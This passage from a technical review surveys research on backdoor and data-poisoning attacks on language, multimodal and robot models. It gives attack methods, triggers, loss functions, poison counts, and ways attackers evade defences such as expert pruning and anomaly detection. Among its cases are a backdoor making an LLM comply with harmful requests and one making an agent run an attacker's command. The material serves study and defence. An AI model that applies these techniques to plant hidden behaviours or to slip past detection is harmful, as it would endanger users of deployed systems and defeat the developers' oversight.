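Wang and colleagues found that checking for experts that handled an unusual number of tokens did not reveal the backdoor, even when they made detection easier by putting the trigger in every input. The altered experts still handled fewer tokens than the median expert. A trigger makes up only a few tokens of a prompt, so it changes the totals very little. On Mixtral, it raised one altered expert's share of tokens from 19.6% to 22.8%, while the other's fell slightly.

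They then gave the defender a trusted copy of the original Mixtral and tested whether its statistics could distinguish the backdoored model from one with harmless fine-tuning. They measured this by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Changes in the router's weights scored 0.43 and changes in its choices 0.49. The size of the experts' outputs scored 0.88 and flagged 55% of test prompts on the backdoored model with 1% false alarms. For recognising individual triggered inputs, a combined score reached only 0.58 and caught 9% of them.

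Comparing weights with the trusted copy identified both altered experts, but the harmless fine-tuning had changed the same experts by similar amounts. This test may be too strict, because the researchers deliberately trained the same parts in both models, and a downloaded model in which only two experts of one layer had changed would already be suspicious. An attacker could avoid this by fine-tuning all the experts, which worked about as well as fine-tuning two.

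Clustering the hidden states of incoming requests failed when 1% to 5% of the requests contained the trigger and became reliable when 10% or more did. Few deployed models would receive such a high share of triggered requests, but a defender could apply the same idea to a heavily poisoned training set.

The evidence is thinner for state-space models. Le Mercier and colleagues found a narrow band of Mamba blocks in which unusually large activations almost perfectly tracked the model's failures. These activations could become a warning signal for malicious prompts, but they didn't test this on a model with a backdoor. BadViM's extra loss term would probably make clustering harder, because it moves triggered images into the target class's region. Wu and Zhang didn't test any detector that uses the model's state. Detectors based on unusual attention weights don't work on a purely state-space model,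 because it has no attention weights.

### Pruning, rerouting and merging

If a backdoor sits in little-used experts, deleting those experts should remove it. Wang and colleagues tested this, along with a method that keeps every expert but redirects tokens away from the least-used ones. Neither method requires the defender to know the trigger or which experts the attacker altered. The table shows how often the attack produced the insult, the rating of ordinary answers out of ten, and accuracy on an unrelated product-classification task.

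| Model and defence | Attack success rate | Answer rating | Product accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, none | 100.0% | 5.89 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, delete experts | 0.0% | 3.27 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, redirect tokens | 18.0% | 5.30 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, none | 100.0% | 5.43 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, delete experts | 0.0% | 2.93 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, redirect tokens | 0.5% | 4.47 | 47.0% |

Deleting experts removes the backdoor but also much of the model's ability, because an expert that is idle in one task may be essential in another. Redirecting tokens reduces ability less, especially on OLMoE, where each layer has more experts that can process the redirected tokens. Both defences rely on the attacker having chosen little-used experts, and the results with busy experts suggest that an attacker could often evade these defences with little downside.

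General repairs did worse. Ordinary weight pruning left the attack on Mixtral with a success rate of 85.5%, and fine-tuning on 4,000 clean examples left it at 92.5%. Restoring the altered experts from the original model stopped the attack completely, and a defender who has the original could find those experts by comparing weights. Restoring them would also discard any useful training they had received, and would be much less attractive if the attacker had changed every expert.

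No one has tested whether merging experts removes the behaviour. Averaging an altered expert with clean ones would shrink the attacker's change, but the merged expert would also process more tokens, so the behaviour might persist.

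## Robot policies and world models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It is built much like a vision-language model that answers in free text, and an attacker can backdoor it in similar ways. But each output moves the robot and so changes the next image the model receives.

### From an instruction to a sequence of actions

At each step, the model receives one or more camera images, the instruction and, in some designs, the current positions of the robot's joints. For a robot arm, the output is often seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and predicts the interval as if it were a word. SmolVLA, a smaller model, predicts 50 actions at a time. The robot acts,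 the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times in one task.

These models learn by imitating demonstrations, many recorded while a person controls the robot remotely. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated action given the images and the instruction. An attacker can therefore poison a demonstration by changing what the camera shows, what the instruction says or how the robot moves.

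A wrong action may have no lasting effect, or it may ruin the task. Suppose e_t is the hand's distance from the correct path, each step adds an error b, and the model corrects a share c of the existing error after each new image:

$$e_t=(1-c)\,e_{t-1}+b$$

If each step adds 1 mm of error and the model corrects nothing, the robot's hand is 10 cm off after 100 steps. If the model corrects half the accumulated error at each step, the hand is never more than 2 mm off. Other mistakes can't be corrected, such as opening the gripper before the hand reaches the plate. The share of wrong actions is therefore a poor measure of an attack, and most researchers run the whole task and record whether the robot completes it.

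### A backdoor that makes the robot drift

*BadVLA* (2025) presents an attack that makes a robot fail its task when a trigger is in view. The attacker is an outside firm that trains the model for a customer, so the attack assumes training access.

In the first stage, the attacker retrains the part of the model that processes images, f, while keeping a frozen copy of the original, f_ref. If x_i is a clean input and x̃_i is the same input with the trigger, the loss is

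$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_i\lVert f(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\lVert f(\tilde x_i)-f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the vectors for clean images as they were. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the vectors for triggered images away from the clean ones. The average cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.21. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. The rest of the model never learns to act on the vectors from triggered images, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears, but the attacker doesn't choose how.

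The researchers tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of manipulation tasks. With the trigger in view, the backdoored models completed at most 5% of the tasks in any suite. Without it, they completed 93% to 100%, compared with 95% to 98% for unpoisoned models. SpatialVLA, tested on three tasks in another simulator, had a success rate of 0% with the trigger and 70% without it. Some triggers were simulated everyday objects. The robot's hand usually started on the normal path and drifted until it missed the object, so a monitor that looks for a single abrupt movement might not detect the drift.

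An unpoisoned robot also fails some tasks, and the paper's attack success rate allows for this. If S is the backdoored model's completion rate and S⁰ the unpoisoned model's, it is

$$\min\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{S^0_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{S^0_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

The first factor measures how much the trigger reduces completion relative to an unpoisoned model facing the same trigger. The second lowers the score if the backdoor damages ordinary performance. The score, averaged over the four suites, ranged from 96.1% to 98.3% depending on the trigger.

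The paper also reports that ordinary data poisoning fails on these models. The researchers added a trigger to some inputs and paired those inputs with random actions. The resulting models completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. We can learn little about backdoors from a model that can't do anything, and another group got a very different result.

### When poisoned demonstrations are enough

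*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares existing attacks under common conditions and adds a new one, BackdoorVLA, which needs only poisoned demonstrations. Each poisoned demonstration has an extra object in the scene, an extra word in the instruction, and a sequence of movements different from the one requested. The models trained with the ordinary loss on a dataset in which 4% of the demonstrations were poisoned. An attack counted as successful only if the robot carried out the attacker's whole sequence, which is much harder than making a task fail.

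| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulated | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| SpatialVLA | Simulated | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | Simulated | 48.2% | 75.5% |
| π0-fast | Physical arm | 50.0% | 60.0% |

The simulated figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites, and success rates varied widely among them. On OpenVLA, the attack succeeded every time in one suite but only 19.2% of the time in LIBERO-10, where the tasks are varied and each has few demonstrations. The paper also reports about 43% for π0-fast in simulation.

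For the physical tests, Li and colleagues trained two backdoored models, which put the same object in different places when triggered, and ran 200 trials. They also tested TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the gripper open. With a visual trigger, TabVLA succeeded 94.0% of the time on π0-fast in simulation but only 20.0% on the real arm, so simulated results may greatly overstate how well an attack works on a real robot.

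BackdoorVLA also had the advantage that Li and colleagues controlled how long the model trained, which a data contributor could not do. The attack's success rate rose during training and later declined, and they chose training lengths that balanced attack strength, ordinary performance and cost. A victim who trained for longer might end up with a weaker backdoor.

The attack was less effective with both triggers than with the word alone. Averaged over the three models, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with only the word, 46.2% with only the object and 58.4% with both. The text trigger was also stronger in the image-editing experiments on modality collapse, although on these three models the object still worked by itself.

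Li and colleagues reran *BadVLA* on all three models and reported average attack success rates of 98% to 100%. They classify it as data poisoning, but it depends on a special loss and a staged training procedure, so those rates don't show what someone who only contributes demonstrations could achieve. They also counted every failed task as a success for that attack. SpatialVLA models with a BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 14% to 23% of LIBERO-10 tasks without a trigger, so a trigger that did nothing could score about 80% by this measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate the attack's effect from the model's own failures.

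### Backdoors with an off switch

A backdoor may be detected if it activates every time its trigger is present. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) describe a backdoor that a second signal can suppress. They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations. Half of these pair the trigger and an activating word in the instruction with the attacker's movements, while the other half pair the same trigger and a suppressing word with the correct movements. Because the inputs in the two halves differ only in that word, the model learns to use it to choose between the two sets of movements.

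The trigger is a small offset in the joint positions reported to the model, and one version also requires a pattern in the image. The attacker first computes the offset with a substitute model, then needs only poisoned demonstrations to plant the backdoor. Activating it requires more access, because the attacker has to influence both the joint readings and the instruction while the robot is in use. Only a major supplier of the data could realistically reach a 20% poison rate.

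Syeda and Elmahallawy tested SmolVLA on recordings of two tasks. The two suppressible versions of the attack succeeded 63% to 71% of the time with the activating word and never with the suppressing word. With the suppressing word, 86% to 95% of predictions were close to normal. The models completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks. In tests of OpenVLA on LIBERO, the attacks succeeded 24% to 50% of the time with the activating word and at most 3% with the suppressing word. OpenVLA doesn't take joint positions as a separate input, so the researchers wrote the offset into the instruction, which means they tested a text trigger.

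These success rates aren't comparable with those for BackdoorVLA. On SmolVLA, the main measure is whether the first action predicted from a recorded frame is close to the attacker's. In one test of complete 50-step predictions, 66.7% of the steps matched, but the robot wasn't moving or receiving new images. A demonstration on a physical arm used scripted movements, not a poisoned model. The study shows that a word can switch the attacker's predicted actions on and off, but not that the attack would work over a whole task.

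The evidence that these backdoors are hard to detect is mixed. A detector that looks for unusual actions flagged only 1% to 18% of triggered inputs on SmolVLA, compared with 96% to 98% for an earlier backdoor with no suppressing word. But a detector that compares the overall distribution of actions flagged both versions on both tasks. The paper claims that the attacks evaded all three main detectors on OpenVLA, but its results show this only for the suite with the longest tasks.

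### How predictions become plans or training data

A world model predicts how an environment will change. Given a state ẑ_k and a possible action u_k, it predicts the next state and often a reward:

$$\hat z_{k+1}=T(\hat z_k,u_k),\qquad \hat r_k=R(\hat z_k,u_k)$$

Feeding each predicted state back into the model produces an imagined future. An early error can affect every later state, and *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that small corruptions can compound in this way.

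A robot can use a world model to plan. It predicts the total reward of several sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again. Suppose a box blocks the robot's path, and the world model predicts a total reward of 2 for stopping and −50 for driving on. If a backdoor makes the model predict that the box will disappear, the predicted reward for driving on might rise to 5. The planner would then choose to drive on, even though it is working correctly.

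A world model can also replace a simulator, so that a policy trains on predicted futures instead of on a real robot. It can generate new demonstrations too. A video model continues a recorded scene according to a written prompt, and a second model infers the actions that would produce the movement. Developers can then train a vision-language-action model on the video and actions. Liu and colleagues point out that one compromised generator could produce many poisoned demonstrations and so affect models that never trained on the attacker's original data.

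### Safe recordings that produce harmful ones

Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) tested parts of that scenario in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*. Their attacker sells robot recordings and can change only the video frames, by amounts meant to be imperceptible. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe. The changes take effect only when the customer feeds the recordings to a world model. The attacker needs no access to the customer's training but must have the world model's weights, which is plausible if the customer uses a public one.

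The full demonstration uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. The attacker alters a starting image that contains a trigger object so that the world model's predictions become unusable unless the policy takes one particular action. The policy therefore learns to take that action whenever the trigger is present.

Rathbun and colleagues trained policies this way inside DINO World Model, on a simple task with a single wall, after altering 5% of the starting states. They trained with five random seeds and tested the policies in the environment's ordinary simulator. When the trigger was present, the poisoned policies chose the attacker's action far more often than unpoisoned ones did, and in the example shown the agent ran into a corner instead of reaching its goal. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies did the task as well as the unpoisoned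 ones. The experiment demonstrates the full attack, from altering images to producing a backdoored policy, but only in a small simulated environment.

The work on vision-language-action models is a proof of concept. Rathbun and colleagues altered images so that Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video world model, would respond to a safe prompt as if it were a dangerous one. For example, given a prompt to put a toy in a gift box, the model might generate a video of a robot putting in a bomb. They tried nine dangerous objects in three simulated scenes, with 20 videos per object in each setting, and judged the videos by eye. The table shows their results averaged over the nine objects.

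| Camera position | Attack, vague prompt | Attack, specific prompt | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the world model | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 41.7% | 26.1% | 1.1% |

The attack worked best when the world model had the least information. A customer can provide more by writing specific prompts, but the attacker chooses the scene and camera position and can make them unfamiliar to the model. The success rate also varied between objects, from 5% to 100% in the most favourable setting. Many failed attacks still produced useless videos.

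Rathbun and colleagues did not train a vision-language-action model on these videos. Some of the videos showed objects appearing from nowhere or the robot gripping them in impossible ways, and the model meant to infer the actions did not generalise to the new scenes. The experiment therefore shows that safe-looking images can yield videos of dangerous behaviour, but not that a robot would learn from them.

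### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack that poisons the world model's own training data. It studies VaViM, which predicts driving video, and VaVAM, which uses VaViM's internal representation to plan a car's path. The attacker, who has access only to the data, adds clips to VaViM's fine-tuning set. Each clip starts with four frames edited to include an oncoming delivery rider in distinctive clothing, followed by the four original frames, which have no rider. VaViM learns that such a rider disappears and the road becomes clear.

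Shuai and colleagues then trained the planner on correct driving paths, with the poisoned world model frozen. The table shows results when the rider appeared in all four input frames. A plan counts as unsafe if the car continues when it should slow down or stop.

| World model | Rider missing from forecast | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
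| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The clean model also left the rider out of its forecasts fairly often, so the poisoned models' omission rates need to be compared with that baseline. At the 5% poison rate, about 93% of the forecasts without the rider led to an unsafe plan. The planner was trained on correct data, so the error came through the world model. On clean inputs, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on image quality and path accuracy, so a developer who checked only those scores would have had no reason for concern.

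Two look-alikes served as controls. A rider in different clothing produced both failures 24.6% of the time, and a bicycle in the trigger's colour did so 31.4% of the time. Shuai and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its trigger, but those rates are high for a safety failure. The backdoor could sometimes endanger ordinary cyclists, and road tests with cyclists might expose it.

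Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths with what the car should have done. The plans didn't control a car, so the experiment can't show whether a later forecast would include the rider again in time for the car to brake. It also covers only one pipeline and one kind of trigger.

### An effect that outlasts its trigger

A world model with a memory can keep reacting after a trigger has gone. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, designed a backdoor to do this. Their attacker trains and publishes a world model that somebody else uses, so the attack needs training access followed by a component release. The part that chooses actions stays unchanged, but the attacker uses it during training to find out which predictions lead to the desired action. The loss has four terms:

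$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_a\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}}$$

The first loss term is the world model's ordinary loss, and the second keeps decisions normal when no trigger has appeared. The third pushes the model towards the attacker's action while the trigger is visible, and the fourth does the same for the steps after the trigger disappears.

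Huang and colleagues tested three agents in simulators. The trigger was an object that appeared halfway through each episode and stayed for about 16% of it. The table shows the average distance between the agent's action and the attacker's on two control tasks, where 0 is a perfect match. "After" covers a period as long as the exposure.

| Agent | Clean, during | Clean, after | Backdoored, during | Backdoored, after |
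|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.952 | 0.945 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.217 | 0.866 |

DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer have a recurrent memory that they update at every step, much like the hidden state of a state-space model. Both stayed under the attacker's control after the trigger object was gone. TD-MPC2 plans from a short window of recent images, and it behaved much like a clean agent once the trigger disappeared. The same pattern held on the other benchmarks, although the attacker's control was usually less precise. Across all tests, backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of the clean agents' ordinary performance.

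The memory alone doesn't produce this persistence. When Huang and colleagues removed the fourth term on one DreamerV3 task, the post-trigger distance rose from 0.008 to 0.799, while control during the exposure barely changed. A long-lasting effect may therefore be much harder to create through data alone. Each result comes from only 10 episodes per task, and none of the tests used a real camera.

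### What an inspection of the data can miss

The recordings in Rathbun and colleagues' scenario show safe behaviour, so neither inspecting them nor training a policy directly on them would reveal the poisoning. Corpus filters that examine only the original recordings could miss it for the same reason. The customer would also have to check what the world model generates. People could recognise the dangerous videos in this study, but the world model's own safety filter and an automatic check that the video matched the prompt were unreliable or completely ineffective without further adaptation.

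Even watching the output might not reveal the reinforcement-learning attack, because no single prediction has to show anything dangerous. The harm comes from which actions lead to usable predictions. A tester could look for this pattern by trying many actions from the same starting image and checking whether the predictions make sense for only one of them.

The poisoning in the BadDreamer clips is visible only across successive frames. Each frame can look plausible, and the driving paths are correct, but a rider in the fourth frame is gone in the fifth. Software that tracks objects between frames could flag this before training. After training, the model's forecast looks like an empty road, and a monitor would have to compare it with what the camera records next to detect the error.

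A customer who downloads the TrojanWorld model has no poisoned data to inspect and must rely on testing its behaviour. For the two agents with recurrent memory, a test that ended when the trigger left the scene would miss the later failures. For TD-MPC2, a brief exposure could make the backdoor look minor. On one task, the backdoor reduced performance by 17.9% when the trigger appeared briefly mid-episode and by 99.8% when it stayed in view throughout.

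## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

The attacks described so far poisoned anywhere from less than 0.001% to more than half of the training data. It is less clear how much poisoned data they would need on a larger dataset.

One hypothesis is that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, because clean examples dilute the poison. The other is that it needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. They diverge quickly as datasets grow:

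| Hypothesis | 1 million examples | 1 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 0.01% | 100 poisoned examples | 100,000 poisoned examples |
| Fixed number of 250 | 0.025% of the data | 0.000025% of the data |

If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples, a developer gains some protection just by collecting more data. If it depends on the number, collecting more data doesn't protect the model, and it gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 examples.

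### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the best evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. It reports on 72 text-only language models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, and models of the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attacker had data-only access.

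The researchers measured how far the trigger raised the text's perplexity, which is high when words are hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

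Larger models had larger corpora in these runs, so the extra clean text might have weakened the poison while the bigger model learned more from each poisoned document, cancelling out the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that model size matters in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three sizes of model on the same amount of text with the same poison rate, and their strongest attack succeeded 13.1% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The most informative part of the earlier experiment is therefore the runs with half and double the usual data, which vary the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. The attack worked about equally well in these runs, but they cover only the two smallest model sizes.

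A second experiment resumed training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more of them when they were concentrated in fewer training steps, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates.

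### The same question in fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The poison count again mattered far more than the rate. They fitted a formula to the results, in which A is the attack success rate, k the poison count and n the size of the dataset:

$$A = 0.86\; n^{-(0.86^{k})}$$

By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They call the number near-constant because it grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so this one shouldn't be used to extrapolate to a billion examples.

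The clean data in this experiment always included as many refused harmful requests as there were poisoned examples, and only the number of harmless requests grew. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the developer added many more refusals.

The training settings could matter more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With the 1,000-example dataset, lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

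### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish, switching language and complying with harmful requests are fairly simple behaviours, and the researchers say more complex ones may need more data. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a simplified test, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

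Hu and colleagues tried a harder attack, a backdoor meant to make a software agent run an attacker's command even after three further rounds of clean training. They counted a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. In a test with a weaker trigger than the one behind the 92.7% result, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the lowest rate was 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish.

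So 250 poisoned examples aren't enough for every attack. We can't tell from this test whether this attack needs a fixed share or a larger fixed number, because the corpus size stayed the same and the number of poisoned examples fell along with their share. Each setting was trained only once, which probably explains why the lowest rate did slightly better than the middle one.

### What the poison rate does to ordinary performance

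Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how poison affects a model's predictions on clean text. If ε is the poison rate, they measure the relative rise in perplexity and find that it approximately follows a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity with poison}}{\text{perplexity without poison}}-1\;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

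A simple argument gives a = 2. At the best setting of the weights, small changes in any direction barely change the loss, so a shift in the weights proportional to ε causes damage proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss is smooth and the clean optimum is well defined. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in practice.

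Their alternative is an exactly solvable regression model. It assumes that each example informs only one of the model's P coordinates, and that extreme values are fairly common, with the chance of exceeding t falling as t^(−q). The learner clips values above a cutoff τ. A higher cutoff preserves more of the rare clean information but gives each poisoned example more influence. The learner picks the cutoff that minimises the total damage, and the result depends on how P compares with the number of examples D.

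If P/D stays fixed as the poison becomes rarer, each coordinate has only a few clean examples, and one poisoned example can overwhelm them. The damage is then roughly Kτ^(−q) + K′ετ², where K and K′ are constants, and the best cutoff gives

$$\Delta\propto\varepsilon^{\,q/(q+2)}$$

If data is ample, every coordinate has many clean examples to dilute the poison. The damage is the square of a sum of two terms, one proportional to τ^(−(q−1)) and the other to ετ, and the best cutoff gives

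$$\Delta\propto\varepsilon^{\,2-2/q}$$

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold in the first regime and a hundredfold in the second. Simulations of the regression model matched both predictions.

The evidence from language models is weaker and served more to motivate the theory than to test it. Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included gibberish or language-switching poison. The power law fitted approximately, but its exponent changed with model size and during training. To connect these results to the theory, they treated training time as the cutoff and assumed that training lasted about as long as the theory requires. They checked one model, with 168 million parameters, for the heavy tail that the theory also requires and found signs of it.

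None of this measures attack success, so it neither supports nor contradicts the fixed-number claim, but it suggests that the rate still matters for side effects. Suppose an attacker always uses k examples, so that ε = k/D, and that C and a stay the same. Growing the corpus from 1 million to 1 billion examples would then shrink the damage to ordinary performance about 32-fold if a = 0.5 and 1,000-fold if a = 1, making the poisoning harder to notice. This is an extrapolation, since the theory may not hold at very low rates and the experiments used higher rates than most attack studies.

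### Competing with clean examples of the same concept

A third possibility is that the poison's effect depends mainly on how many clean examples there are of the concept it targets, and hardly on the rest of the corpus. Shan, Ding and colleagues proposed this for text-to-image models in *Nightshade* (2023). In one dataset of 600 million captioned images, about 0.1% of captions mentioned dogs, and more than 92% of concepts each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions.

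Nightshade is a clean-label targeted poisoning attack that makes a model draw, say, a cat when a user asks for a dog. With data-only access, the attacker alters dog photographs much as in *Shadowcast*, so that a public model represents them as cats. With 200 altered images, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on a model trained from scratch on 1 million pairs, and 87% to 91% on three released models updated with 100,000 new pairs.

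When Shan and colleagues added clean images related to the target concept, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging about 2% of the concept's clean images. If a concept makes up 0.1% of the corpus, a corpus of 1 million examples has 1,000 clean images of it and the attacker needs about 20 poisoned ones. A corpus of 1 billion has 1 million clean images and the attacker needs about 20,000, so the requirement looks like a fixed share of the corpus. But if the concept is an obscure artist with 1,000 images in either corpus, about 20 poisoned images are enough in both, and the requirement looks like a fixed number.

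The same reasoning may explain why backdoors in language models seem to need a fixed number of poisoned examples, since adding clean text without the trigger adds nothing that competes with them. It also fits the difficulty Yang and colleagues had in linking other captions to pictures of people, who appear in many photographs with other labels.

Clean examples from earlier training seem to matter much less than those mixed in with the poison. The released models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 images related to each concept, compared with 2,260 for the model trained from scratch. Yet a cruder attack with mismatched captions had a success rate above 90% on both kinds of model with 1,000 poisoned pairs. If the 100,000 new pairs had the same mix as the old data, they contained only about 160 clean images per concept, far fewer than the 1,000 poisoned ones.

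### When clean data helps the attacker

Later work shows that clean data of the same kind can also strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all contained the same trigger name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, written in response to requests with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger name, and never otherwise.

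They suggest that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal whether the behaviour belongs to the task or to the name, because the two always occur together. Clean lists without the name settle the question. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q (here between 0 and 1) is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants. With the constants they chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. No amount of clean data can push L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the attacker still needs enough poison. In the experiment, that was about 500 examples.

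The clean lists don't contradict the poison, unlike the clean images of dogs in Nightshade. Replacing the lists with general instruction data reduced the German answers to zero, so the effect depends on the clean examples closely resembling the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-3-4b-it, another small language model, and in a digit classifier, but they didn't test pretraining.

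### Counts and rates in multimodal attacks

The table lists poison counts and rates for attacks on multimodal models. The success rates are defined differently, so they show only whether an attack worked with that amount of poison.

| Attack | Stage | Access | Poison count | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one image in CLIP | Pretraining | Data-only | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
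| Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, one image | Pretraining | Data-only | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Bansal and colleagues, CLIP backdoor | Pretraining | Data-only | 75 | 0.0025% | 95.3% |
| Carlini and Terzis, CLIP backdoor | Pretraining | Data-only | 300 | 0.01% | About 50% |
| Shan and colleagues, new model | Pretraining | Data-only | 200 | 0.02% | 96% |
| Shan and colleagues, updated Stable Diffusion XL | Fine-tuning | Data-only | 200 | 0.2% | 91% |
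| Yang and colleagues, sheep to aeroplane | Fine-tuning | Data-only | 125 | 0.08% | 94% (top ten results) |
| Bansal and colleagues, altered OpenAI CLIP | Fine-tuning | Component release | 1,500 | 0.3% | 94.6% |
| Token by Token, both outputs | Fine-tuning | Data-only | – | 1% | 44.6–63.1% |
| DPOison-VL, traffic lights | Fine-tuning (preferences) | Data-only | About 246 | 2% | 98.0% |
| Hidden in the Noise, emotion or speaking rate | Fine-tuning | Data-only | – | 3% | Over 95% |
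| BackdoorVLA, simulated robots | Fine-tuning | Data-only | – | 4% | 48.2–75.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues, mismatch | Fine-tuning | Data-only | 250 | 4.8% | 91–100% |
| CBV, captions | Fine-tuning | Data-only | – | 5% | 83.8–87.7% |
| BadDreamer, both failures | Fine-tuning | Data-only | – | 5% | 86.2% |
| Fortier and colleagues, speech | Fine-tuning | Data-only | – | 5–7.5% | 93.7–99.2% |
| Connector attack, PandaGPT | Fine-tuning | Component release | 50 | 10% | 74.5–99.4% |
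| Wan and colleagues, masked diffusion | Fine-tuning | Data-only | – | 20–40% | 90.0–98.5% |
| VLOOD, inserted phrase | Fine-tuning | Training access | 3,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

Among attacks for which both figures are available, the number of poisoned examples varies by a factor of 1,000 and their share of the training data by a factor of 500,000. This fits the idea that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned examples better than a fixed share, but it is weak evidence because the researchers chose the numbers themselves and attacked different models with different aims.

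All the pretraining results concern CLIP or text-to-image models. The attacks on models that answer in free text, on speech models and on robots all poison fine-tuning data, and their poison rates don't transfer directly to pretraining. A 5% poison rate in a dataset of 400 million pairs would require 20 million poisoned images. Some vision-language studies, such as VLOOD, poison half of the fine-tuning data, which is plausible only for an attacker who assembles the training set.

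Low rates in small datasets are also hard to interpret. In a test of CleanSight, a defence for vision-language models, the attacks themselves failed at a poison rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples would contain only five poisoned ones, so an attack could fail because either the share or the number was too small.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of the multimodal studies in the table varied corpus size, model size and poison count together in pretraining. Carlini and Terzis probably came closest, using two datasets and several model sizes.

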